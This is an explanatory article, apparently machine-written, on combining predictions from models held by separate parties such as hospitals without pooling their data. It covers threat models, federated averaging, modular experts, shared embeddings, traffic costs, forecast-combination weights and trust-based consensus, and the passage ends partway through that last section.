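# Combining models across private datasets without pooling the data

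## Who holds what, and what each party wants kept secret

Hospitals, banks and companies hold records that would help other organisations make better predictions, but law, contracts or competition mostly prevent them from sharing those records. Joint prediction is one way around this. Each organisation, or *party*, keeps its records and trains its own model on them. For each new case, several parties run their models, and a procedure combines the outputs into a single prediction. The subject draws on statistics, machine learning and cryptography, because the combined prediction must be accurate and the exchange must not reveal what the parties want kept secret.

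In this example, five hospitals, A to E, are not allowed to pool their records. Hospital A has just admitted a 70-year-old with pneumonia and heart failure. Its staff want to know how many days the patient will stay, or how likely the patient is to return within 30 days of going home. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025), which tested the Comet models on 10,000 cases for each question, notes that good forecasts of length of stay help hospitals manage beds and limit delays in discharge. A is a small general hospital and has treated few patients like this one. B specialises in hearts and C in lungs, D is a large university hospital, and E serves a town with many elderly people.

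How much a hospital gains from the others depends a good deal on the hospital. *Beyond federation* (Dziedzic, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2021) describes a cardiac and a respiratory hospital whose models may each do badly on the other's kind of patient, so both have a reason to ask for the other's predictions. *Simulating Federated Learning to Enable Multi‐Hospital Collaboration for Lumbopelvic Alignment Estimation* compared models that estimate an angle at the base of the spine from images. At two hospitals with few images, the hospital's own model was off by 11.1 and 16.5 degrees on average, against 5.2 and 7.0 for a model trained on all the hospitals' images. Two hospitals with many images gained nothing from the pooled model. In *Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia*, pooling raised AUC by only 0.007 to 0.017 over site-specific models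 on four prediction tasks. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is guessing. Both studies measured the gain from pooling data, and joint prediction may not achieve all of it. The spine results also suggest that the hospitals with the most useful answers may have the least reason to ask for anyone else's.

### Models, answers and errors

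A *model* is a formula that turns measurements into a prediction, and its *parameters* are the numbers in the formula. Suppose A's model for length of stay is

$$\text{days} = 1 + 0.05 \times \text{age} + 2 \times (1 \text{ if the heart is failing, otherwise } 0).$$

For the 70-year-old, the formula gives 1 + 3.5 + 2 = 6.5 days. Its parameters are 1, 0.05 and 2. A chose them by looking for values that brought the formula's results close to the actual lengths of stay in its *training data*, the past patients whose length of stay it already knew. A neural network may have millions of parameters, but they are chosen in the same way.

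The usual measure of closeness is *squared error*. If the patient goes home after 4.5 days, the prediction was off by 2 and its squared error is 4. The *mean squared error*, or MSE, is the average over many patients: errors of 1, −1, 2 and 0 days give (1 + 1 + 4 + 0)/4 = 1.5. Squaring makes large misses expensive, so one error of ten days counts as much as a hundred errors of one day. (The Comet tests used the average absolute error in days, which has no such effect.)

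Mendler-Dünner, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Test-time collective prediction*, put the task formally. There are $K$ parties; party $k$ holds a dataset $\mathcal{D}_k$ and a finished model $f_k$. For a new case $x'$ they look for a rule $\mathcal{M}$ such that

$$p^*(x') = \mathcal{M}(f_1(x'), \ldots, f_K(x'))$$

has a small squared error. They add two conditions: no party has to share data or parameters, and there is no extra set of labelled cases on which to test the models or train the rule. The simplest $\mathcal{M}$ is the plain average. If the five hospitals answer 6.5, 5, 9, 7 and 7.5 days, the joint prediction is 7.

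A party can predict readmission in more or less detail. A *soft answer* gives a probability for every possible label, such as 0.45 for "readmitted" and 0.55 for "not readmitted". A *hard answer* gives only the more likely label. The choice can change the combined prediction. Suppose three hospitals put the chance of readmission at 0.45 and two put it at 0.9. A vote over their hard answers gives "not readmitted" by three to two, but their soft answers average 0.63 for "readmitted".

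In the most restricted arrangement, called *query-only access*, a hospital can send a case to another hospital's model and read the output, but it cannot see the model's parameters or training data.

### Different patients, or the same patients measured differently

The example so far assumes that the hospitals hold the same measurements for different patients. This is called a horizontal split, because in a single table of all the records, each hospital would own some of the rows. *Data Distribution in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, a post from the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of banks that each hold complete transaction records for their own customers. A horizontal split makes joint prediction easy to set up, since each hospital can train a complete model alone and every model can take any query.

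In a vertical split, the parties hold different columns about the same people. NIST's example is a bank with a customer's transactions and a credit agency with the same customer's rating. In medicine, *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor, 2026) gives the example of one hospital that diagnoses respiratory disease from lung images and another that uses respiratory tests. Here, hospital A cannot write a query for hospital C's model, because A lacks C's measurements. C has to find the patient in its own files, so the hospitals must first link their records, which may itself reveal who the patient is. Training a separate model on each party's columns can also lose information. If a patient is in danger only when the scan and the blood test are both abnormal, a model that uses only one of them cannot capture that, and neither can an average of two such models.

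Hospitals that record the same measurements can still differ in two ways, according to Bourgerie and colleagues. Their mix of patients may differ while the link between measurements and outcome stays the same, as when one hospital treats the young and another the old. Or the link itself may differ, as when hospitals apply different standards for diagnosing high blood pressure. Bourgerie and colleagues consider the second case rather rare. Length of stay may well be an exception, since a hospital's discharge policy affects it directly. D's model could be excellent for D's patients and off by two days for every patient at A.

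### The roles and the three secrets

The *asking party* sends a query, and the *answering parties* run their models on it. In *CaPC Learning* (Choquette-Choo, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021), any hospital can take either role. Many designs add a *coordinator* that holds no patient data, for instance a server that collects the answers. CaPC has a more limited helper, a "privacy guardian", which adds random noise to the vote and never sees how any single hospital voted.

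Three things need protecting, and different people would want each of them.

The query describes A's patient, and removing the name does not make it anonymous. Lin, Liu and Wang (2025), in *Striking the Perfect Balance*, consider platforms where several doctors assess one patient. In their attack, a dishonest doctor matches attributes such as race, age and weight against a public table that includes names, and can then link the confidential part of the query, such as a diagnosis, to a name. Medical values change over time, so an exact match is unlikely, and they count the attack as a success when the nearest public record lies within a set distance of the submitted one.

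A model is valuable in itself, and organisations often treat its parameters as intellectual property (*Enabling Federated Inference via Unsupervised Consensus Embedding*, 2026). In Lin and colleagues' account, the platform steals the model. It sends a doctor made-up cases, trains a copy of the doctor's model on the stored replies, and then drops the doctor without paying. The platform can do this without access to the parameters, provided it can query the model often.

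The training data are the records of the answering hospitals' past patients. Someone who holds a person's record may try to work out from a model's answers whether that record was in the training data, which is called *membership inference*. If the model was trained only on tuberculosis patients, membership reveals the diagnosis, which an insurer or employer could use. A therefore risks exposing its patient by asking, and the other hospitals risk exposing their models and past patients by answering.

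### Curious, dishonest and colluding parties

How much work it takes to protect private information depends on whom it must be protected from, which is specified in a *threat model*. The usual starting point is the *honest-but-curious* party, which follows the agreed procedure exactly but tries to learn what it can from everything it receives. For example, Hospital B answers A's query correctly but keeps a copy and studies it. A *malicious* party may do anything, including sending false answers, tampering with messages, or stopping halfway. *Colluding* parties combine what they have each seen.

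*An Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Architecture for Cross-Institutional Collaborative RAG* (2026) offers the standard defence of the milder assumption, for a consortium whose members let a language model draw on each other's private documents. It argues that members will not cheat, because a later audit would find the traces, and will not collude, because that also leaves traces and each conspirator could report the other. For poisoned data or altered models, this seems reasonable among hospitals that have signed a contract. The argument is weaker for collusion, because two hospitals that have each kept a lawful log of their own messages can compare the logs outside the joint system, which will have no record of it. *Information Leakage in Data Linkage* (2025), on matching records of the same people across databases, counts such collusion as something honest-but-curious parties may do.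 It also describes a party between honest-but-curious and malicious, which would cheat but is deterred by the embarrassment and punishment of being caught. A real hospital is probably closer to this than to either extreme.

Designers also have to say how many parties may be corrupt at once. *SoK* (De Viti, Anand and colleagues, 2025), a survey of protocols that compute on secret inputs, distinguishes an honest majority, where fewer than half are corrupt, from a dishonest majority, where all but one may be. With five hospitals, an honest majority allows at most two corrupt hospitals, and a dishonest majority allows up to four. In CaPC, colluding hospitals cannot read the query or the models, however many of them there are, but the protection of the training data weakens in proportion to their number. Both protections hold only if the privacy guardian colludes with nobody.

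NIST's *Implementation Challenges in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* acknowledges that it is often very hard to tell which threat model is realistic, and that choosing the wrong one can leave a deployed system underprotected.

### Confidentiality and privacy

*Confidentiality* means that nobody reads the inputs (A's query, the other hospitals' parameters, and their records). *Privacy* means that the result does not reveal the inputs. Neither property guarantees the other. NIST's *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* calls them input privacy and output privacy, respectively.

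Take the average of 7 days again, and suppose the hospitals compute it with a cryptographic protocol that hides each hospital's answer from the others. If A, C, D and E then share their answers of 6.5, 9, 7 and 7.5, they can work out B's. Their four answers add up to 30, and five answers with an average of 7 add up to 35, so B answered 5. The protocol still meets the definition of confidentiality used by De Viti and colleagues, which is that a party learns nothing about another party's input beyond what the final output reveals. Here the output, combined with the other four answers, reveals B's exactly. Over many queries, answers recovered this way can carry information about B's patients. The standard remedy is to add calibrated random noise to the result, which gives a mathematical bound called differential privacy. Noise in the result doesn't protect the query, however. If A sends its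 query unencrypted, B's staff can read about the patient.

### What the literature calls it

This work appears under several names. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call it test-time collective prediction, where "test time" is when a trained model is applied to a new case. *Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Prediction using Random Forests* and Jarin (2021) both use the term *privacy-preserving collaborative prediction*. In the first, clinics each train a model and together answer a client's private query. Jarin's system, PRICURE, serves several model owners for tasks such as classifying medical images.

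The newer term is *federated inference*, by analogy with federated learning, in which parties train one shared model by exchanging parameter updates. Its definition varies. *Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to any scheme where a central server queries models that stay with their owners and combines the replies, including schemes with older labels such as one-shot federated learning, edge ensembles and federated ensembles. *Federated Inference* (Seo, Catak and colleagues, 2026) limits it to systems that keep the query, the parameters and each model's answer hidden and reveal at most the final result.

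| Name | Used by | Who sees the individual answers |
|---|---|---|
| Test-time collective prediction | Mendler-Dünner and colleagues | The parties, who exchange them |
| Federated inference | Dhasade and colleagues | The central server |
| Federated inference | Seo and colleagues | Nobody |
| Confidential and private collaborative learning | Choquette-Choo and colleagues | Nobody; the asking party gets the winner of a noisy vote |

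The server-based scheme of Dhasade and colleagues is not federated inference by the strict definition, although Seo and colleagues list it under that name in their table of research. The difference matters in practice because the server uses the individual answers to keep the joint prediction accurate when fewer than half of the parties return corrupted ones. If E's model breaks and returns 90 days for every patient, a server that sees all five answers can spot the fault at once. Where every answer stays hidden, the parties have to build that check into the encrypted computation or go without it.

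## Choosing what to exchange: parameters, parts of models or answers

The five hospitals can cooperate while they train their models, or train separately and cooperate only when a patient like A's arrives. If they exchange parameters, each hospital gets a model it can run in-house, so A doesn't have to share its patient's details. But the parameters may contain traces of the training records. If the hospitals exchange only answers, each keeps its model in-house, but A has to send its patient's details to the others. The options below are ordered by how much of its model a hospital shares, from most to least.

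### Federated averaging

In *federated averaging*, the basic form of federated learning, a server sends every hospital the same starting model. Each hospital trains that model for a while on its own patients and sends back the changed parameters. The server averages them and returns the result, and the next round begins. If hospital $k$ has $n_k$ of the $n$ records and its parameters after local training are $\theta_k$, the new shared parameters are usually

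$$\theta = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\theta_k.$$

Suppose only hospitals A and B take part, with 1,000 and 4,000 patients. After local training, A's formula adds 2 days for heart failure and B's adds 3. The shared value becomes 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.8, and both hospitals start the next round from there.

Averaging makes sense only if each parameter does the same job in every hospital's model, so the models need the same architecture, meaning the same arrangement of layers and parameters. The hospitals also have to train at the same time. Apheris, a Berlin company that runs federated training for drug companies, warns that synchronising less often reduces network traffic but lets the sites' models drift apart, which often lowers the final accuracy. A hospital can leave at any round, but its earlier updates have already gone into every parameter, and the only sure way to remove them is for the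 others to return to a version from before it joined and retrain.

### One exchange of finished models

In *one-shot federated learning*, each hospital fully trains its model and sends it to a server once. The server either keeps all the models and combines their predictions, or trains a new model to imitate them (distillation). The hospitals don't need to train at the same time, and if the server only combines predictions, their models can have different architectures. But the server holds a complete copy of every model, so the method doesn't suit an owner who treats the parameters as confidential. A hospital that changes its mind can ask for its model back, but it can't check whether anyone kept a copy.

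Access to neighbours' whole models does not always improve a party's predictions. Lanier, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Neighbor Trust for Collaborative Deployment in Model-Agnostic Decentralized Learning*, tested FedPAE, a method in which each party downloads its neighbours' models and keeps the combination that does best on its own labelled cases. Each of the 50 parties had a small, lopsided share of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. When all parties used the same architecture and had about 25 neighbours, FedPAE reached an accuracy of 0.780, against 0.775 for parties that trained alone. With mixed architectures and about four neighbours, it reached only 0.739, against 0.791 for training alone. One likely reason is that when a party has few labelled cases, chance partly determines which combination it picks.

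### Modules trained apart and joined later

A hospital can also train one part of a model and release only that. The main example is a language model from Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, which Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, describe. It is a *mixture of experts*: in each layer, several small networks (the experts) stand side by side, and a *router* picks which of them process each token, a token being a word or a piece of one. If $x$ is the list of numbers that represents the token and $M_i$ is expert $i$, the layer computes

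$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} w_i\, M_i(x),$$

where the router scores every expert on $x$, keeps the $k$ best (four, in the full model) and turns their scores into weights $w_i$.

Normally a developer trains the experts and the router together on all the data. In FlexOlmo, Ai2 first trains a model with 7 billion parameters on public text. Each data owner takes a copy, adds a second expert beside the public one, and trains only the new expert and its row of the router on private data. The owner then hands over the expert and the row. Stacking the rows into one router joins the parts without further training. Because every owner trained against the same frozen public model, the experts also work with each other. An owner can join at any time, but has to start from that public model.

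One test used public web text and three sets of data that stood in for private ones (mathematics, code and educational text). It allows a direct comparison of several ways to combine what the owners learned, by average score over 24 tasks:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public data only | 36.9 |
| Finished models, parameters averaged | 39.6 |
| Finished models, answers averaged with weights | 43.4 |
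| Separately trained modules, joined | 46.7 |
| The same, with the router tuned on public data afterwards | 47.8 |
| One mixture of experts trained on all the data, with twice the computation | 51.5 |

The joined modules recovered about two-thirds of the gain from pooling the data, or three-quarters once the router was tuned. Without training against the frozen public model, they scored only 38.8. Averaging the models' answers worked better than averaging their finished parameters, which suggests that the parameters of differently trained models diverge too much for a single average at the end to work well.

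In the full test, with seven stand-ins for private data and 31 tasks, the public model averaged 42.4 and the joined model 52.4, a gain of 24%, although the abstract gives the average relative improvement as 41%. Most of the gain came on tasks that the public model could hardly do. Its score rose from 8.2 to 48.5 on mathematics and from 1.1 to 17.2 on code, but only from 68.7 to 70.8 on general multiple-choice questions. Every owner who trained the public model further on their own data alone lowered its average score, because the model forgot other things.

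A data owner can withdraw much more cleanly here than in federated averaging. When Shi and colleagues deleted the news expert and its router row, the news-writing score fell and the other scores barely changed. After the deletion, the joint model contains nothing trained on the news data, but anyone who copied the expert still has it.

Releasing an expert can also expose some of its training text. Shi and colleagues took 10,000 documents from the mathematics data, gave the model the first 32 tokens of each, and counted a document as extracted if one of ten continuations nearly matched the original. They extracted 0.7% of the documents from the joined model and 1.6% from a complete model trained on the same data. The test also counted 0.1% as extracted from a public model that had never been trained on them, presumably because some openings have only one obvious continuation. A rate of 0.7%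 may be tolerable for a publisher, but for a hospital it would mean exposing about 70 of every 10,000 patient notes almost word for word. Shi and colleagues recommend that owners of sensitive data train their experts with differential privacy, which limits the effect of any one record.

### Intermediate representations

A hospital that won't release any part of its model can still share something the model computes. A neural network turns a case into a list of numbers, an *intermediate representation*, and then turns that list into a prediction. Two hospitals' networks produce different lists for the same patient, so one network can't use the other's list. *Enabling Federated Inference via Unsupervised Consensus Embedding* gets round this with CE-FI, a method that adds two small layers to each party's existing model.

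One layer translates the model's own list into 256 numbers in a common format. To train it, all the parties run the same unlabelled cases through their models, then adjust their translation layers until the 256 numbers for each case are similar across parties and different from those for other cases. The other layer turns the 256 numbers into a prediction. Each party trains its own version to imitate its existing model's answers on the shared cases. The training needs no labels and doesn't change the existing models. When A has a new patient, it sends the 256 numbers to the other hospitals, which return a score for each label. A keeps the answer from the hospital whose scores look most confident.

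The gains were largest when the parties had trained on different classes. In one test with three parties that had trained on CIFAR-10 pictures with no classes in common, the output of a randomly chosen party was right 33% of the time, and CE-FI was right 94% of the time. When each party lacked one class, the figures were 86% and 96%. All these parties started from large image networks pretrained on broad collections of pictures. When the parties trained their networks from scratch on a heavily skewed split, the average gain over working alone fell from 33 percentage points to 11.

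CE-FI gave no gain in some settings. On motion-sensor recordings where only a few parties knew some of the activities, its usual rule for picking an answer scored 37%, against 39% for a random party. It also gave no consistent improvement with ten parties that had trained from scratch on separate classes, some on a single class.

CE-FI's design also limits B's output layer to what A's network kept. If A's network discards the detail in a lung scan that C's specialists would look for, C can't get it back. In the tests with different architectures, accuracy depended on which party had produced the 256 numbers. The shared cases, however, need not match the task exactly. When the parties trained the extra layers on pictures from a different collection, CIFAR-100, CE-FI lost some accuracy on CIFAR-10 but still beat working alone.

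The 256 numbers may also reveal something about the patient. The CE-FI experiments tested this by giving an attacker what any participant would have, the shared pictures and the numbers that go with them. The attacker trained a network to turn the numbers back into pictures, but the results showed neither what was in the originals nor their class. This is mildly reassuring about the picture but not about the diagnosis, because the numbers are meant to let B predict a label. B learns what its own model predicts for A's patient, and in medicine that may be the sensitive part.

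A party leaves by no longer replying, and takes its model with it.

### Answers only

With query-only access, a hospital keeps its finished model and uses it to answer queries about cases that others send. This arrangement is the least demanding, since the hospitals must record the same measurements and use the same labels, but can use any kind of model and don't have to prepare shared data. Seo and colleagues argue that it suits owners whose models are already finished and legally separate, for whom joint retraining would be costly or raise regulatory problems. A hospital can withdraw at once by refusing further queries, unless others have already trained their own models on its answers.

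In return, hospital A has to send out its patient's details, either unencrypted or with encryption that slows each query. The other hospitals' systems have to be running whenever A sends a query, and their answers can still reveal information about their past patients.

Lanier and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost by not sharing parameters in the setting that suits parameter sharing best, where all parties use one architecture and have many neighbours. Parties that trained alone reached an accuracy of 0.775. The best parameter-sharing method reached 0.870, and two others reached 0.842. The researchers' own method, which exchanges only queries and soft answers, reached 0.844, which is nearly three-quarters of the largest gain over training alone. Its parties also train on each other's answers, so 0.844 is not a measure of what simply averaging finished models would achieve. With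 mixed architectures, the parameter-sharing methods could not run, and exchanging answers raised accuracy from 0.791 to 0.865.

### What each option costs in traffic

A model with 10 million parameters of 4 bytes each is 40 MB. Over 100 rounds of federated averaging, a hospital uploads 4 GB and downloads another 4 GB. A soft answer over ten labels is ten 4-byte numbers, or 40 bytes, so 10,000 answers come to 400 KB, one ten-thousandth the size of the parameter uploads.

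That ratio leaves out the queries, which also have to travel. With small colour pictures of 3,072 bytes each, like those in CIFAR-10, the traffic between A and one other party looks like this:

| What travels | Total | How it adds up |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, 100 rounds | 8 GB | 40 MB up and 40 MB down per round |
| A finished model, once | 40 MB | One upload |
| Pictures and soft answers, 10,000 cases | 31 MB | 3,072 bytes out and 40 back per case |
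| CE-FI's 256 numbers and the answers, 10,000 cases | 11 MB | 1,024 bytes out and 40 back per case |

CE-FI appears to send the least data per case, saving about 2 KB on each connection, but the three parties in its test first had to exchange 1.79 GB to train the translation layers. It would take roughly 440,000 cases to offset that exchange. CE-FI's main advantage is that the picture stays with the party that holds it.

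Large queries can reverse the order. If each case were a 1 MB scan, 10,000 queries would transfer 10 GB, more than federated averaging does in total. Queries also continue for as long as the hospitals cooperate, whereas training ends. The length-of-stay model's queries are short rows of measurements, so traffic hardly matters either way.

Sharing parameters means sending more data when models are large. Shi and colleagues' full model has 37 billion parameters in eight experts, which works out at about 4.3 billion for each private expert. At 4 bytes per parameter, an owner would have to send 17 GB, though only once.

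### What drug companies have done

The best-documented consortia are in the drug industry, and they exchanged parameters. *MELLODDY* (2022) reports that ten pharmaceutical companies each improved their own models, on average across tasks, by training with the others. The project extended *multi-task learning*, in which one model learns several related predictions at once, across companies. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) describes the platform and is by Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, a group that includes staff of Novartis and Bayer.

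The more recent case is OpenFold3, a model that predicts how proteins and the molecules bound to them fold together. Drug companies adopted it before its official release, according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*. They had reason to pool what they knew, because only about 10,600 of the more than 240,000 protein structures in the main public archive contain an approved or experimental drug, according to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*.

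AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda trained OpenFold3 further on 20,167 private structures that never left the companies' own systems. On 1,056 structures held back for testing, the share of drug molecules placed correctly (within 2 ångströms) rose from 28.9% to 46.8%, and the share of high-quality predictions of the contact surface rose from 35.6% to 52.1%, according to Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data*. The joint model was 10 to 11 points ahead of the best public model. It also beat every version trained on a single company's data, which is the more useful comparison for a company deciding whether to join.

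Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* describes a training run in which five companies each ran 16 high-end graphics processors for close to a month. Each update was about 2 GB. All five companies had to finish a round before the next could start, so if one took 24 seconds longer than the others each time, 100 rounds took 40 minutes longer. Apheris chose this strict timing so that every company would contribute equally. Before training, the companies had to agree on data formats, quality thresholds and a way to split off test cases, and each had to get the software through its own security review. A company that wasn't ready had to wait for the next cycle.

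The run took under ten weeks. In a successor project, AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson are now training a joint model of how tightly small molecules bind to proteins.

The members' ownership of the resulting model probably matters. A drug company may want to patent the molecules it queries, so it has good reason to prefer a model it can run privately, even if that means releasing parameter updates. A hospital that already has a working model and asks about one patient at a time may well weigh this differently.

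### Which to choose

A hospital should first check whether the others' answers can improve on its own model's. In Lanier and colleagues' method, each party sends its neighbours some cases whose outcomes it already knows and compares their answers with its own. A could do this with a few hundred discharged patients, subject to the same privacy rules as any other query. If the combined answers don't clearly beat A's own model, A should keep using that model alone and try again when its patients change. Hospitals that already have plenty of data are the most likely to see no clear gain, like the two in the spine study that gained nothing even from pooled images. A gain is also unlikely where the neighbours have never seen the relevant outcomes, and Lanier and colleagues note that their method won't help parties whose neighbours all have data only on entirely different classes.

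If combining the models brings a real gain, the choice of what to exchange depends mostly on whether it is more important to keep the query or the models secret. If the query is more important, and the parties can agree on one architecture and timetable, federated averaging is the natural choice and has the strongest record in practice. Parties that can't keep a common timetable, or want to be able to withdraw, can train separate modules on a common public model, with differential privacy if the records are sensitive. Exchanging finished models once makes sense only among parties that would trust each other with the models anyway. If keeping the models secret is more important, or they are already finished and all different, it is better to exchange answers. CE-FI is worth the extra setup if the raw case can't leave the party that holds it, the parties have unlabelled cases in common, and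 they don't mind the others learning a predicted label.

The five hospitals already have trained models of different kinds, and their queries are short, so they should exchange answers. D, the large university hospital, may find that it gains nothing by querying the others. It would then do best to use only its own model for its patients, and to answer the others' queries only if it gets something else in return.

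## Weighting the answers without a shared test set

The plain average of the five hospitals' forecasts for A's patient is 7 days. It gives each forecast the same weight, although the models are probably not equally accurate for a 70-year-old with pneumonia and heart failure. A developer would normally set the weights by measuring each model's accuracy on labelled cases that none of the models had trained on. The hospitals share no such cases, and each has only its own records.

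### If the errors were known

Suppose three models have mean squared errors of 1, 4 and 4. Suppose also that each model's errors average out to zero, and that they are independent, so that knowing one model's miss doesn't help anyone guess another's. If the weights $w_k$ add up to 1, the MSE of the combined forecast is

$$\sum_k w_k^2\,\text{MSE}_k.$$

With equal weights this comes to (1 + 4 + 4)/9 = 1.0, so the average is no better than the best model alone. The sum is smallest when the weights are proportional to 1/MSE:

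$$w_k = \frac{1/\text{MSE}_k}{\sum_j 1/\text{MSE}_j}.$$

Here 1/MSE is 1, 1/4 and 1/4, which add up to 1.5, so the weights are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The combined error is 4/9 + 4/36 + 4/36 = 0.67. This is a third lower than the best model's error, because the two poor models' errors sometimes cancel the best model's. *Forecast combinations*, a 2022 review by Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, traces the idea to a 1969 article by Bates and Granger on combining pairs of forecasts and covers the fifty years of work that followed.

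### When the models make the same mistakes

Errors are rarely independent. Suppose $K$ models each have an error variance of $\sigma^2$, and the errors of every pair have a correlation of $\rho$ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always move together). The variance of the average is then

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right).$$

More models shrink only the second term. The table gives the share of a single model's squared error that is left after averaging.

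| Correlation | 5 models | 28 models | Any number of models, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 4% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 44% | 33% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 68% | 61% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 92% | 90% | 90% |

Public-health forecasters have run into this limit. In *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, Dudley and Eisenberg (2025) studied the models that research groups submitted to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during the COVID-19 pandemic. The errors of the case forecasts had an average correlation of about 0.60. On a scale where 1 is the error of a naive forecast that repeats the latest figure, a combination of 28 models had an error of 0.66, the best single model 0.67 and the median model 0.87.

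Dudley and Eisenberg calculate that 28 independent models would have reached 0.03 even if each had an error of 0.95. That is too optimistic. They divide the absolute error by 28, but it is the squared error that falls by that factor. The absolute error falls by √28, or about 5.3, to 0.18. With a correlation of 0.6, on the other hand, the formula predicts that 28 models of median quality should reach 0.87 × √0.614 = 0.68, which is close to the actual result. (The correlation comes from forecasts of cases and the errors from forecasts of deaths, so the match may be partly luck.)

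Language models from different companies also share many errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had them make rough estimates of quantities and found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different models. Mistakes in the answer key explained little of this correlation. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best model alone scored 90.5%. When several models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Choosing only good models may not help, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more similar among accurate models than among weak ones, and also more similar among models from the same developer.

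The hospitals' models should overlap less, since they train on different patients. But if no hospital records whether patients have someone at home to look after them, all five models will underestimate how long patients without that help will stay.

Correlation between the models' errors also changes the best weights. Take two models with MSEs of 1 and 4 and an error correlation of 0.6. Inverse-MSE weights of 4/5 and 1/5 give a combined MSE of 1.18, which is worse than the better model alone. The best weights are 1.08 and −0.08, which subtract a small fraction of the second model's prediction. The second model's weight turns negative whenever the correlation exceeds the ratio of the smaller root-mean-square error to the larger, here 1/2.

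### Why equal weights are hard to beat

A formula gives the best weights for any pattern of correlations, but it requires estimates of those correlations. Wang and colleagues report that combinations that ignore the correlations have usually done better than those that try to account for them, because the estimates are so poor. Often a plain average, which needs no estimates, does better still. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle, since the weights it beats ought to be optimal. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) cites Smith and Wallis's explanation that estimating the weights adds error. When the best weights are nearly equal, this error outweighs the benefit of using them instead of a plain average.

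Estimating weights from only a few records can make the combined answer worse. If two independent models both have an MSE of 4, equal weights give a combined MSE of 2. But an MSE estimated from ten records is typically off by about 45%, so one model can easily look twice as good as the other by chance. Weights of 2/3 and 1/3 then give a combined MSE of 2.22, which is 11% worse. Estimated weights help only when the models really differ a lot in accuracy, as specialist hospitals' models probably do on each other's patients.

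One way to estimate the models' reliability uses only the pattern of their answers to many unlabelled questions. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) tested several such methods on language models. When each model gave a single answer, the paper's own method was right 72.4% of the time, against 62.3% for majority voting. The advantage of label-free methods seems to be smaller when the models give probabilities. A plain average of those probabilities scored 70.8%, and SkillAggregation, one of the label-free methods, scored 73.2%. Agreement is a poor guide to which models are right where most of them make the same mistake, as on the Colombian law questions. Hospitals have better evidence of reliability, because they know how long their past patients stayed.

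### Hospitals that test each other

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use those past patients to set the weights for each new patient. Their method borrows the statistician Morris DeGroot's 1974 model of how a panel of experts reaches agreement.

1. Each hospital finds the records in its own files that most resemble the new patient.
2. It sends the measurements from these records, without the outcomes, to the other hospitals, whose models return forecasts.
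3. It compares every model's forecasts, including its own model's, with what actually happened. If $\text{MSE}_{ij}$ is the error of hospital $j$'s model on hospital $i$'s records, then hospital $i$'s *trust weight* for hospital $j$ is

$$\tau_{ij} = \frac{1/\text{MSE}_{ij}}{\sum_k 1/\text{MSE}_{ik}}.$$

4. Each hospital replaces its forecast for the new patient with the average of all the forecasts, weighted by its own trust weights. Everyone repeats this with the updated forecasts until they all have the same number.

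Two records resemble each other when the straight-line distance between their measurements is small. The hospitals should put the measurements on a common scale first, or a ten-year difference in age will outweigh the presence or absence of heart failure. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend using the nearest 1% to 10% of the records, because chance variation in the outcomes distorts a test on too few records and a larger share brings in patients unlike this one.

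If each of the five hospitals tests the other four models on ten of its records, a new patient requires 5 × 4 × 10 = 200 test forecasts. The hospitals could instead have the other models forecast all their records once and store the results. Either way, each hospital reveals its past patients' records to the others. To count as federated inference in Seo and colleagues' strict sense, the test itself would have to run under encryption.

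Three hospitals and a new patient are enough to follow the arithmetic. Suppose the tests come out like this:

| Tested on the records of | MSE of A's, B's and C's model | Trust in A | Trust in B | Trust in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 4 | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 |
| B | 2, 1, 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| C | 4, 4, 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

The models of A, B and C forecast 4, 6 and 9 days. In the first round, each model replaces its forecast with a weighted average of all three. A's becomes 4/7 × 4 + 2/7 × 6 + 1/7 × 9 = 5.3 days, B's 6.25 and C's 7.7. After three rounds the forecasts are 6.2, 6.4 and 6.7, and they settle at 6.5. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that 20 to 30 rounds are enough.

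The final forecast can also be computed without repeating the rounds. It is a weighted average of the three original forecasts, and the weights $w$ are the only ones that add up to 1 and stay the same after another round, meaning that $w_j = \sum_i w_i \tau_{ij}$ for every hospital $j$. Here they are 21/65 for A, 20/65 for B and 24/65 for C, which gives (21 × 4 + 20 × 6 + 24 × 9)/65 ≈ 6.5. PageRank, Google's original method of ranking web pages, solves the same kind of equation, with links in place of trust.

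### How a party gains weight by trusting itself

C ends up with the highest weight, although A trusts it least of the three and B trusts it no more than A. The reason is C's trust in itself. Como, Fagnani and Proskurnikov (2022), in *Reaching Optimal Distributed Estimation Through Myopic Self-Confidence Adaptation*, analyse the same averaging process and give a formula for the effect. If $z_i$ is party $i$'s trust in itself and $\pi_i$ is the weight it would get if nobody counted their own forecast, then its final weight is proportional to

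$$\frac{\pi_i}{1 - z_i}.$$

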